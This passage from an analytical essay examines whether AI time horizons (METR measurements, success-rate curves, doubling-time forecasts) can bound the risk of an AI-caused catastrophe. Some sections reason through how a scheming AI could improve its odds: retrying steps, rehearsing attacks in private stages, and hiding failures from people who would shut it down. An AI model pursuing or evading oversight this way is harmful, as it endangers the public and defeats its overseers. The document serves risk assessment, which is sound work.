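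A defender of Jurkovic could explain all these cases differently, by arguing that Claude's time horizon is much longer in formal mathematics than on METR's tasks. The two horizons were about equal in 2025 but may have diverged since. If Claude now has a time horizon of years for writing Lean proofs, its success there is consistent with the fourth step.

This saves the fourth step but weakens the sixth. If the same generation of models can have a time horizon of a week for one kind of work and years for another, the margin of 50 applies only to catastrophes that require work like METR's tasks. Anyone using the margin would first have to show that AI isn't also unexpectedly strong at the work of causing a catastrophe.

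### What a checker contributes

One reason to doubt this is that mathematics has unusually good ways of catching mistakes. In Lean, a small piece of code called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this makes proofs an ideal job for language models. A model may write nonsense, but the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

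Formal proof checking makes it much easier to divide the work. An agent that needs a theorem can rely on another agent's proof without reading it, because the checker has approved the proof and the theorem is stated precisely. Agents can then combine thousands of proofs without anybody understanding the whole. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, and says he doesn't yet understand all the arguments in them.

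The early failures on Fermat's Last Theorem show that agents need an up-to-date record of each other's work as well as a checker. The agents in those attempts were writing Lean too, but they still lost track of the project.

A checker also can't decide what is worth proving. Metz points out that someone has to write a specification before an AI can verify that a program meets it, and that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong in use. When Google DeepMind's agents verified the messaging app Signal's encryption code, people defined the scope and prepared agents for separate roles, including writing specifications, proving them and directing the other agents. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the agents produced 5.3 million lines of Lean to verify the finished program and flagged 1% of the code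 for people to review.

An AI planning a catastrophe could check some of its work, such as whether a program runs or a payment arrives. But no program can confirm that a lie will still be convincing next month, or that a government will react as the plan assumes. If such a judgement is wrong, the AI may find out only after basing much of the plan on it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI models could solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The comparison is apt because no program can check a wedding plan either, though an AI planning a catastrophe would also face people trying to stop it.

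The commenter is right that total labour should not be compared with a time horizon. The longest task that cannot be broken into smaller ones is shorter, but it is unclear by how much. The mathematical projects cannot settle this, because they had checkers to verify the work and faced no opponents. It is safer to assume that the task takes a month than a year, which leaves a margin of only about a factor of four on METR's tasks.

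### Whether hours measure difficulty

Jurkovic and the commenter both assume that a task's length is a reasonable measure of how hard it is. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* disputes this. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, the mathematics of communication, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, the Arctic route from the Atlantic to the Pacific. It would be strange to conclude that Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard as Shannon's.

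A task can be hard because it takes a lot of labour or because it is difficult to work out how to do it. One of the essay's examples, shovelling a canal across Mexico by hand, would take an enormous number of hours but very little skill. Another, convincing Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine, might take a single conversation, but only if someone knew what to say.

The essay also proposes testing any measure of AI agency by whether it helps describe differences between people. Nobody would explain Isaac Newton's achievements by the time horizon of his mind. A reader replied that AI systems may have different weaknesses from people, so a measure could be useful for one but not the other. For example, working memory limits what people can do, but aliens with vastly more of it might differ from each other mainly in other ways. This is a good reply, because losing track of a long task may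 be a major weakness of AI models even if it explains little about Newton.

Another reader defended METR's results as an observed regularity, like the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Such a regularity can be useful even if nobody can explain it, but this defence supports METR's trend more than Jurkovic's argument. Forecasting progress on software tasks requires only that time horizons on those tasks keep growing steadily. Jurkovic's argument compares software tasks with a plan to kill 100 million people, which makes sense only if an hour of work on one is roughly as hard as an hour of work on the other.

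Difficulty also depends on who does the task and with what tools. Another comment under the essay gives the example of maths contest problems that become easy with the right tool. It adds that the time a person took can overstate the difficulty, because the person may have missed an easier way.

Existing AI models show that task length in hours can be a very misleading measure of ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed only two minutes at making coffee, and about a year later a newer Claude model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. An AI with a 2,000-hour time horizon might still be unable to cause a catastrophe that depends on something like changing a head of state's mind, while 40 hours might be enough for one that depends on a great deal of work that happens to be easy for AI. Only the second possibility is a problem for Jurkovic's argument, since the first would make people safer than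 he claims.

### An infinite time horizon

A fully general AI would be hard to place on METR's scale. If "fully general" means that it can do anything a human professional can do at least as well, then there is no task length at which it fails and people succeed, so its time horizon relative to people is infinite. One of the original METR paper's main authors calls this a good argument.

If so, task length must stop limiting an AI at some point between a week and infinity. The commenter guessed about a month. This is plausible if long tasks mostly require a few general skills, such as keeping good notes, noticing mistakes and revising a plan. A year-long project would then need the same skills as a month-long one, only for longer. An AI that had mastered them could become able to do 2,000-hour tasks almost as soon as 167-hour ones, and the last factor of twelve in Jurkovic's margin would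 provide no protection.

However, some people do month-long assignments well but never finish a doctoral thesis. Many of them run out of money or interest, which need not be a problem for an AI. But others choose a bad question and don't realise it until the third year, and a month-long assignment doesn't test whether someone would make that mistake.

The argument for infinity also depends on what a time horizon means. METR leaves out failed attempts when it times a task, and a task that takes successful people ten years is usually one that most people would fail, however long they had. An AI that succeeded at half of such tasks would have a time horizon of only ten years by METR's method, yet it would be more capable than almost any human. So an AI could match or surpass people at a finite time horizon, but we can't work out from the definition of general AI whether that happens at a month,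 a year or a decade.

Jurkovic's figure also looks too high from this point of view. Few professionals working alone would have an even chance of finishing an unfamiliar 2,000-hour project. Companies and armies complete much larger projects by dividing the work among their members. If a human group could cause a catastrophe without any member who meets Jurkovic's requirement, a group of AI agents might not need one either.

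## Success rates and repeated attempts

A single AI might also succeed by luck. The fourth step of Jurkovic's argument is that an AI cannot complete a 2,000-hour task if its time horizon is shorter than that. But success rates decline gradually as tasks get longer, and there may be no length at which they suddenly drop to zero. An AI that completes one in eleven year-long projects would be of little use to an employer, but that success rate would be far too high if the project were to cause a catastrophe.

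Nobody has tested how often an AI with a 40-hour time horizon would complete a task 50 times as long. Any estimate depends on which curve one fits to METR's results for shorter tasks, and the estimates from two reasonable curves differ by a factor of about 100 trillion.

### A constant failure rate

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed the simplest curve. He assumed that an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a human would need. The AI's success rate then declines exponentially with task length, as radioactivity does with time, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life.

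An AI with a half-life of 40 hours completes 50% of 40-hour tasks, 25% of 80-hour tasks and 12.5% of 120-hour tasks. A 2,000-hour task lasts 50 half-lives, so the success rate is 0.5 to the power 50, or about 1 in 10^15. If this is right, Jurkovic can ignore the chance of a lucky success.

Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many shorter ones, and an AI that fails any of them fails the whole task. An AI with a 50% chance of getting each day's work right has only a 25% chance of getting two days' work right. The explanation also suggests that AI agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

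The curve fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. It has fitted later data less well. A constant failure rate implies that an AI's 80% time horizon is about a third of its 50% time horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, that would put the 80% time horizon at almost four hours, but METR estimated it at about 70 minutes.

### METR's logistic curve

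METR uses a curve with a second adjustable number, the slope:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The slope for Claude Opus 4.6 follows from its time horizons of about 12 hours (720 minutes) at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%:

1. At an 80% success rate, the AI fails once for every four successes, so (70/720)^b = 1/4.
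2. Turning both sides upside down gives 10.3^b = 4.
3. Taking logarithms gives b = 1.39/2.33, or about 0.6.

If newer models with a 40-hour time horizon have the same slope, the rest is quick:

1. A 2,000-hour task is 50 times as long as the time horizon, and 50^0.6 is about 10.5.
2. The success rate is 1/(1 + 10.5), or about 9%.

Other reasonable slopes give lower success rates. When METR gave every AI the same slope, it predicted held-out results more accurately, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026) confirmed this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's figures imply a shared slope of about 0.84, which lowers the success rate to 3.6%. OpenAI's data on its researchers' real tasks imply a slope of about 0.66, but with a time horizon of just over two hours. Extending that curve to 2,000 hours gives a success rate of about 1%.

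All of these figures extrapolate far beyond the data. METR's slopes are based on tasks no longer than 30 hours, so a 2,000-hour task is more than 66 times as long as any of them. Among these tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely increases as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes, then rises steadily. If the pattern changes at 30 minutes, it could easily change again between 30 and 2,000 hours.

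Failures on very easy tasks also affect the result. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's curve as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, despite the better performance, because the curve no longer had to slope so gently to fit the failures on short tasks. The steeper curve would also cut the estimated chance of success on a task 50 times as long as the time horizon from 9% to between 2% and 3%. But an AI's chance of completing a year-long project probably doesn't depend on how often it fails at ten-minute tasks.

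### Why the curves give such different answers

In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. It drew on a new analysis that had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, in which the success rate is 0.5 to the power (t/h)^k, where t is the length of the task and h is the length at which the AI succeeds half the time. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is less than 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and mostly close to 0.6. With k at 0.6 and h at 40 hours, the success rate on a 2,000-hour task is about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,400.

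This is far higher than 1 in 10^15 but less than a hundredth of the logistic estimate. METR's logistic curve fitted the data slightly better, but Ord slightly preferred the new curve because it seemed more plausible before considering the data. He concluded that nobody knows which curve is right for very short or very long tasks.

Even the conclusion that the failure rate falls during a task may be wrong. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curve could have the same shape if every task had a constant failure rate, as long as the rate differed between tasks. Suppose an AI has a half-life of 4 hours on half of all tasks and 400 hours on the other half. It then completes about 47% of 40-hour tasks. On 2,000-hour tasks, it completes almost none of the first kind and 3% of the second, for an average of 1.6%. Someone who looked only at the averages would think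 the AI became less likely to fail as it worked, when in fact the long tasks it completed were all of the second kind.

Experiments that vary task length provide direct support for this explanation. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs in which AI agents did longer and shorter versions of the same kinds of task. A constant chance of failure per step best fit the results in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, the pattern was closer to a sudden drop, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a certain length.

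Zhao also compared repeated runs of the same tasks in METR's data and found no clear sign that the failure rate falls during a task. For five of the best models in the 2025 data, the rate seemed to rise, but this could also happen if the time humans take is only a loose measure of difficulty. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

So the 9% is probably an average over very different tasks, with a high success rate on a few and a rate near zero on the rest. An AI planning a catastrophe can choose its plan, so its chances could be far better than 9% if some workable plan suits its abilities, and close to zero if none does.

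### What reliability buys

Suppose a catastrophe takes 50 one-week steps, all of which must succeed. If each step has a 50% chance of success, the plan works about once in 10^15 attempts, just as with a constant failure rate. At 90% per step, it works 0.5% of the time; at 95%, 8%; and at 99%, about 61%. The plan works half the time if each step has a 98.6% chance of success.

An improvement from 90% to 99% would look modest on a test of week-long tasks, but it would make this plan more than 100 times as likely to work. The improvement would also be very hard to detect. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or unfair. Having one person do each of 300 week-long tasks would take six years of work.

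Current models are probably a long way from this level of reliability. If the failure rate is constant, an AI with a 40-hour time horizon succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes. With METR's logistic curve and a slope of 0.6, the limit is about one minute. The logistic curve predicts a higher chance of success on a year-long task than a constant failure rate does, but a lower chance on short tasks.

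### Trying more than once

An AI with a small chance of success might make many attempts. If each attempt independently has a 9% chance of success, the chance that eight attempts all fail is 0.91 to the power 8, or 47%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 53%. The number of attempts needed depends heavily on the success-rate curve.

| Curve, with a 40-hour time horizon | Success rate on a 2,000-hour task | Independent attempts needed for even odds |
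|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | About 1 in 10^15 | Hundreds of trillions |
| Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 | 0.07% | About 1,000 |
| Logistic, shared slope of 0.84 | 3.6% | 19 |
| Logistic, slope of 0.6 | 9% | 8 |

Eight 2,000-hour attempts would take a person about eight years of full-time work. An AI working at five times human speed, without nights or weekends off, could make them in about four and a half months, plus any delays in the physical world. Several copies could also work at the same time.

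But attempts by the same AI are far from independent. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks close to its time horizon, which take people 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would be expected to complete 99.6% of the tasks within eight tries. But trying again helps only with the mixed third, so even with unlimited attempts GPT-5 would complete only about two thirds of the tasks. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that 83% of sets of repeated runs in METR's data had the same result every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

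An AI that fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge or misunderstands the problem will probably fail again for the same reason, and so will its copies. If two thirds of possible plans are hopeless for an AI and the rest have a 27% chance each, a single attempt succeeds 9% of the time on average. The chance that at least one of eight attempts at the same plan succeeds is then only 31%, compared with 53% if the attempts were independent. Switching to a different plan after each failure would help if the plans don't all fail for the same reason.

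A failed attempt may also alert people. Suppose each failure has a 50% chance of being noticed, and people then shut the AI down. An AI with a 9% chance of success per attempt would eventually succeed only about 17% of the time, even if nothing else limited the number of attempts. To have a 50% chance of eventual success, it would have to hide about nine failures out of ten. Some failures would be easy to hide, such as a program that crashes on the AI's own computer, but a failed attack on a power grid would not.

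An AI might raise its chance of success by doing the risky parts last. Suppose a plan has a private stage and a public stage, each with a 30% chance of success, so that both work 9% of the time. If the AI can repeat the private stage until it works, and can tell when it has, the whole plan's chance of success rises to 30%. Testing a computer attack on a copy of the target is an example of a private stage. Better monitoring inside AI companies helps by making fewer stages private.

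Retrying individual steps raises the chance of success even more than retrying whole plans. An AI that succeeds at each step of the 50-step plan only half the time has about 1 chance in 10^15 of completing it without retries. If it can recognise every failure and has up to seven independent tries at each step, it completes a step 99.2% of the time and the whole plan 68% of the time. It needs about two tries per step on average, so the plan takes roughly twice as much work. The agents formalising Fermat's Last Theorem could retry steps in much this way, because Lean rejected their faulty proofs.

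If instead a third of the steps are impossible for the AI, as a third of the tasks were for GPT-5, the chance of completing all 50 is at most two thirds to the power 50, or about 1 in 600 million. The AI would have to replace about 17 steps with others that serve the same purpose. Its ability to find such replacements matters more than the number of attempts it gets, and METR's success rates don't measure that ability separately.

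### Whether 50% is the right standard

Critics of METR's chart often object that a 50% success rate is too low a standard. Marcus calls it a "low bar" and points out that even Claude Mythos Preview has plenty of room for improvement on METR's tasks at a standard of 80% or 95%. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that real tasks often require success rates of at least 95%, and that the time horizon is much shorter at that standard. These are good objections to using the chart to predict which jobs AI will take over.

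Strict reliability standards apply to a catastrophe only if failure has serious consequences for the AI. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that for a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative, and a higher one would be a bonus. Similarly, even a low success rate at causing a catastrophe should worry the potential victims. Marcus's standard is right for an individual step that has to work the first time, but much too strict for a whole plan that an AI can attempt repeatedly.

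Another objection is that people don't meet a 50% standard on very long tasks either. Ord reads METR's data as showing that its human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and a little over 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Extending a logistic curve through these two points to 2,000 hours, about a year of work, gives a success rate of about 1%. If an AI needs a 50% chance of completing a year-long task to count as dangerous, the same standard would class most of METR's testers as harmless by a wide margin.

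One could therefore ask how long a task must be before people succeed at it more often than an AI. This comparison seems fairer, but the answer depends heavily on the human data. Ord gives a k of about 0.37 for people, so their success rate falls more slowly than an AI's as tasks get longer. On his curve, an AI with a 40-hour time horizon outperforms people with a 90-minute time horizon on tasks of up to almost 8,000 hours. If better-motivated people had a 15-hour time horizon, they would overtake the AI at about 190 hours.

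METR's testers could probably have done better. Epoch AI notes that many of their failures seem to have come from boredom, interruptions or a lack of expertise, and that the way METR paid them encouraged them to guess quickly and give up early. Ord points out that part of the slow decline could also come from averaging over people of different abilities, because the strongest testers would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

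Comparing AI with people helps predict when it could replace them, but an inability argument needs an upper limit on the AI's own chance of success. Suppose a safety assessor wants this chance to be below 1% for a single attempt. With a constant failure rate, an AI with a 40-hour time horizon has less than a 1% chance of completing any task longer than about 270 hours, so its chance of causing a catastrophe that takes 2,000 hours of work is far below the limit. With METR's logistic curve and a slope of 0.6, its chance is below 1% only on tasks longer than about 85,000 hours, or 42 labour-years.

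## How long the margin lasts

The task length that would make an AI dangerous is uncertain, but it doesn't change from year to year, while the longest AI time horizon keeps growing. An inability argument based on time horizons will therefore stop holding at some point. Jurkovic asked whether that could happen within six months of his post.

### Five years of progress in six months

A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings (2^10 is 1,024). Jurkovic assumed that time horizons double about every half-year, so ten doublings would take about five years. They would fit into six months only if progress were ten times as fast, with a doubling every two or three weeks.

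He then looked for breakthroughs of that size, starting with the transformer, which he credited with giving developers the equivalent of 10 to 50 times more computing power, based on an estimate by Epoch AI. He put the normal growth of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it, at threefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes 2.1 years and a fiftyfold gain takes 3.6. Jurkovic multiplied these times by one third, because better algorithms had accounted for about a third of AI progress, and got 9 to 15 months.

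The last step, multiplying by a third, is correct only if the threefold growth comes from algorithms alone. In that case, the transformer was worth two to three and a half years of algorithmic progress, or about a third as many years of overall progress. But effective compute normally also includes growth in hardware and spending. If the threefold rate includes them, there is no reason to multiply, and the transformer was worth 25 to 43 months of overall progress. Jurkovic may have meant algorithms alone and worded this loosely, since Epoch AI's best-known estimate for algorithms is also about threefold a year. He was suspicious of the result himself, and guessed in a footnote that AI would be more than a year behind without transformers.

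Either way, one breakthrough the size of the transformer wouldn't make up five years. It would take about five with Jurkovic's figure, and two or three with the higher one. He supposed that such breakthroughs come once a decade. If they came independently, the chance of five in six months would be about 1 in 400 million, and of at least two about 1 in 800. He pointed out that they aren't independent, because the same money and talent produce all of them and one can lead to another. On the other hand, two years passed between the transformer paper and GPT-2, so even a large breakthrough can be slow to take effect.

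AlphaFold was a bigger jump. Jurkovic thought it brought at least five years of progress in predicting protein shapes, and perhaps decades, but only on that one problem, so he considered what would happen if AI made a jump of that size in programming. AI companies might then be able to automate their research, and the automated researchers might find several transformer-sized improvements in quick succession.

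He put the chance of an AlphaFold-sized jump at under 5% a year for any field where a computer can check the answers and researchers are trying hard. Companies had already spent heavily on programming without getting such a jump, so he gave automated AI research less than a 3% chance of one within six months. Even after a jump, the research would probably speed up gradually, and training a large model takes time, so he arrived at an estimate of under 2%, which he raised to about 3% to allow for unknown unknowns.

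Both of his examples are sudden jumps, but a breakthrough can also make later progress faster. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, brought a jump and a trend two to three times as fast on three of its four measures. The fourth showed no acceleration. A change like that could cut five years to between 20 and 30 months, though it wouldn't close a 1,000-fold gap in six months.

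### How the forecast turned out

No AI reached a 2,000-hour time horizon in the six months. By May 2026, the best models had reached 16 hours, the longest time horizon METR's tasks could reliably measure.

The event didn't happen, which is only very weak evidence that the 3% estimate was good. A forecaster who had said 10% would have given that outcome a probability of 90%, only slightly lower than Jurkovic's 97%.

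His assumed pace of progress is easier to check, and it was too slow. At two doublings a year, a time horizon of 2 hours should have grown to 8 in a year. It grew to about 40 in roughly that time, which is more than four doublings. Some of that rise comes from the change of tasks. GPT-5's time horizon was 3 hours and 34 minutes on the January 2026 collection, and reaching 40 hours from there takes three and a half doublings. The November collection was different again, so neither comparison is exact, but both show well over two doublings.

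Faster progress was already visible when Jurkovic wrote. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, cite a rise from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. That is a doubling every four or five months. They say the year's improvements came from better training for reasoning and largely didn't require bigger training runs.

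The doubling time depends on the starting year and on the tasks. METR (2026) calculated it several ways when it expanded its collection in January:

| Trend measured | Tasks | Doubling time | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original | 196 days | 5.4 years |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.5 years |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 3 years |
| Since 2023 | January 2026 | 131 days | 3.6 years |
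| Since 2024 | January 2026 | 89 days | 2.4 years |

Jurkovic's half-year doubling time is close to the long-run trend. On the faster trend since 2024, his margin would have lasted two or three years instead of five. His conclusion about the next six months would still have held, because progress would have had to speed up about five- or sixfold to use up the margin in that time. But anyone who remembered the post as saying that AI was five years away from being dangerous was mistaken.

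### The same calculation today

The latest figures are a time horizon of about 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. If both are right and the pace stays constant, the dates follow:

| Required time horizon | Hours | Doublings from 40 hours | Time from late 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 167 | 2.1 | 7 months | Summer 2027 |
| One labour-year | 2,000 | 5.6 | 20 months | Summer 2028 |
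| Ten labour-years | 20,000 | 9.0 | 32 months | Summer 2029 |
| A century of labour | 200,000 | 12.3 | 44 months | Summer 2030 |

A row with ten times as many hours has a date only one year later, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. Jurkovic's cautious cut in the labour from a century to one year, a factor of 100, therefore brings the date forward by only two years. If he was wrong about the labour by a factor of ten in either direction, the date moves by one year.

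The same is true of mistakes in measuring AI. The error of 2.3 times that ErnestScribbler considered possible in METR's time horizons equals about four months of progress. Even margins from 20 to 900 correspond to waits of 16 to 35 months at this pace. So years of research into exactly how hard it is to cause a catastrophe might change the expected date less than a change in the pace of AI progress would.

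The answer to Jurkovic's six-month question has also changed. To reach 2,000 hours by summer 2027, time horizons would have to double about once a month, which is 3.4 times the current pace rather than ten times. If a one-month time horizon is enough, they would have to double every 2.9 months, only about a quarter faster than now.

The pace may not stay constant. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time horizon would then reach one year in 16 months instead of 20, and one century in 26 months instead of 44. After 36 months it would be infinite. No real quantity grows like this forever, but even a small, steady acceleration matters most for the highest thresholds. It also makes the labour estimate matter even less, because the time between reaching a one-year horizon and a one-century horizon shrinks from two years to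 ten months.

Jurkovic seems to expect faster progress than the constant trend implies. His median date for artificial general intelligence, around the end of 2027, is more than six months before the table's date for a one-year time horizon.

### Whether progress is speeding up

The most likely cause of a shrinking doubling time is AI that helps build better AI. The best evidence on whether this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report on the 11-week investigation in which METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its old rate.

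METR's main public measurement is a 1.9-fold acceleration in benchmark scores since October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

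When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the rise was catching up, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4, but for a different reason. Rodriguez explains that Ord thinks Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which would bring a one-off improvement rather than a lasting change of pace.

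The researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores are only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic didn't redact, and not the main part. METR says the redacted material made it take the doubling more seriously. The reply is fair, but outsiders can't see that material and have to trust METR's judgement about it. On the public evidence alone, 1.4 is about as defensible as 1.9.

The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. It guessed that AI now causes most of the acceleration, and the timing fits, because the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. By August 2026, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, under supervision, compared with almost none earlier in the year. But METR also thought other causes had played a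 large part in late 2025. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

Staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. If they are right and the company is improving its models only twice as fast, something other than staff time must be holding it back, such as the computing power for experiments. The staff may instead be overestimating their productivity gains. A sceptic made this point about an earlier Anthropic survey, in a discussion shared by LessWrong user wunan, and cited a METR study in which people overestimated how much AI sped up their own work.

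METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident because its view had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

The 3.6-month doubling time already reflects models from the past year, so applying METR's 1.9 directly to it would probably count some of the acceleration twice. But Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration becomes clear when unreleased models are included, while someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump at Mythos. If the unreleased models are the start of a trend that halves the doubling time to 1.8 months, a one-year time horizon is about 10 months away rather than 20.

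### Forecasts after the METR report

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts within a week of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put the world five months ahead of that scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the group's model-based forecasts had given this less than a 4% chance.

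All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI development. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been around 2030.

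The group used several methods to reach its estimate of 2027. Extrapolating the recent growth of AI's research taste, meaning its ability to choose which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Claude automates gives late 2027. The date is mid-2028 when based on researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them. The group also reran its full model, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and got February 2027.

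These methods rely heavily on recent data from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The February date also comes from a model whose predictions had just been badly wrong, and Lifland and colleagues could not say with confidence why. But not all the dates depend on runaway acceleration. The extrapolation of research taste assumes no further speed-up and still gives a date in 2027.

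If they are right, the later dates in the table are too late. A superhuman researcher might not have a 2,000-hour time horizon, but thousands of copies of it could work on building a system that did.

Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, gave a more urgent warning in November 2026. He saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). The article calls this view an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think such extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away.

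Christiano's window is as long as Jurkovic's was, but their forecasts are about different events. Killing "very large numbers of people" need not mean 100 million, and overthrowing a government need not kill anybody. A catastrophe within six months would need a much greater acceleration than METR measured if the labour-year bound is correct, but only a slight acceleration if a one-month time horizon is enough. Much of the disagreement between Christiano and a defender of Jurkovic could therefore be about step 4 of the argument rather than about how fast AI is improving.

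Zvi Mowshowitz takes a middle position in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a bit under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default, but thinks giving it no real chance is clearly a mistake. He also says plans should allow for it taking longer, because a small change in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot.

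### Evidence for slower progress

The researcher Ege Erdil doubts that AI will automate all human work soon. His view is compatible with the table because full automation requires much more than a 2,000-hour time horizon on software tasks. An AI could pass Jurkovic's threshold in 2028 while people still did most of the world's work.

OpenAI's workplace data give a specific reason to expect slower progress. The success rates for March and October imply that the 50% time horizon on real research tasks rose from a bit under an hour to a little over two hours, doubling about every five months. At that pace, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in four years, around the end of 2030. This extrapolation is rough, but it is the only estimate here that uses real work for both the starting point and the pace.

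Naam concedes that exponential growth quickly makes up for even a hundredfold gap between benchmarks and real work, because a hundredfold increase takes only about seven doublings. His stronger objection is that the gap is growing. If it keeps growing, the date when AI reaches a one-year time horizon on real work will fall further and further behind the date when it does so on METR's tasks.

A METR experiment from earlier in 2026 is evidence for the same conclusion. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each further 1% gain, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

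METR gave six AI models a recent speedrun record to improve and up to $10,000 each. At the human rate, that budget should produce a gain of about 4%. The best two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, managed about 1% and 1.5%, and the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original. These results are much weaker than the same generation's performance on long software tasks would suggest. But contestants had already found the easy improvements, and stronger models have come out since.

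The recent pace may not last. Part of it probably came from companies devoting a growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning. That share can't keep growing once it is most of the total, so progress might fall back to the older trend of a doubling every six or seven months. Reaching a one-year time horizon would then take about three years rather than 20 months. But METR's November results show no sign of a slowdown yet.

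The evidence for slower progress is strongest for work that needs judgement. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor as saying he isn't surprised that models still fall short there. A catastrophe would also need such judgement, so this is evidence that the table is too pessimistic. It is weaker evidence that AI research won't accelerate, because people can keep supplying the judgement while AI does a growing share of the other work.

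### Whether anyone would notice a jump

Jurkovic took some comfort in thinking that an AI company would more likely than not have some awareness of a sudden breakthrough as it happened. The company would see one year's worth of progress before it saw five, and a tenfold increase in time horizon before a thousandfold one. If the breakthrough came from automating AI research, the company would at least know that it had automated the research.

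Even a tenfold increase would have been easy to miss with METR's tests in 2026. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called even its expanded collection nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already solved almost everything in it. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of 13, wide enough to contain a tenfold increase. Lee wrote in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the title of their November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

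Companies have other evidence, such as their own benchmarks and how much work the models do. Anthropic expected an acceleration and approached METR for that reason, according to a statement by its co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). So Jurkovic was right that a developer would probably notice something. The size of the change has proved much harder to determine. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

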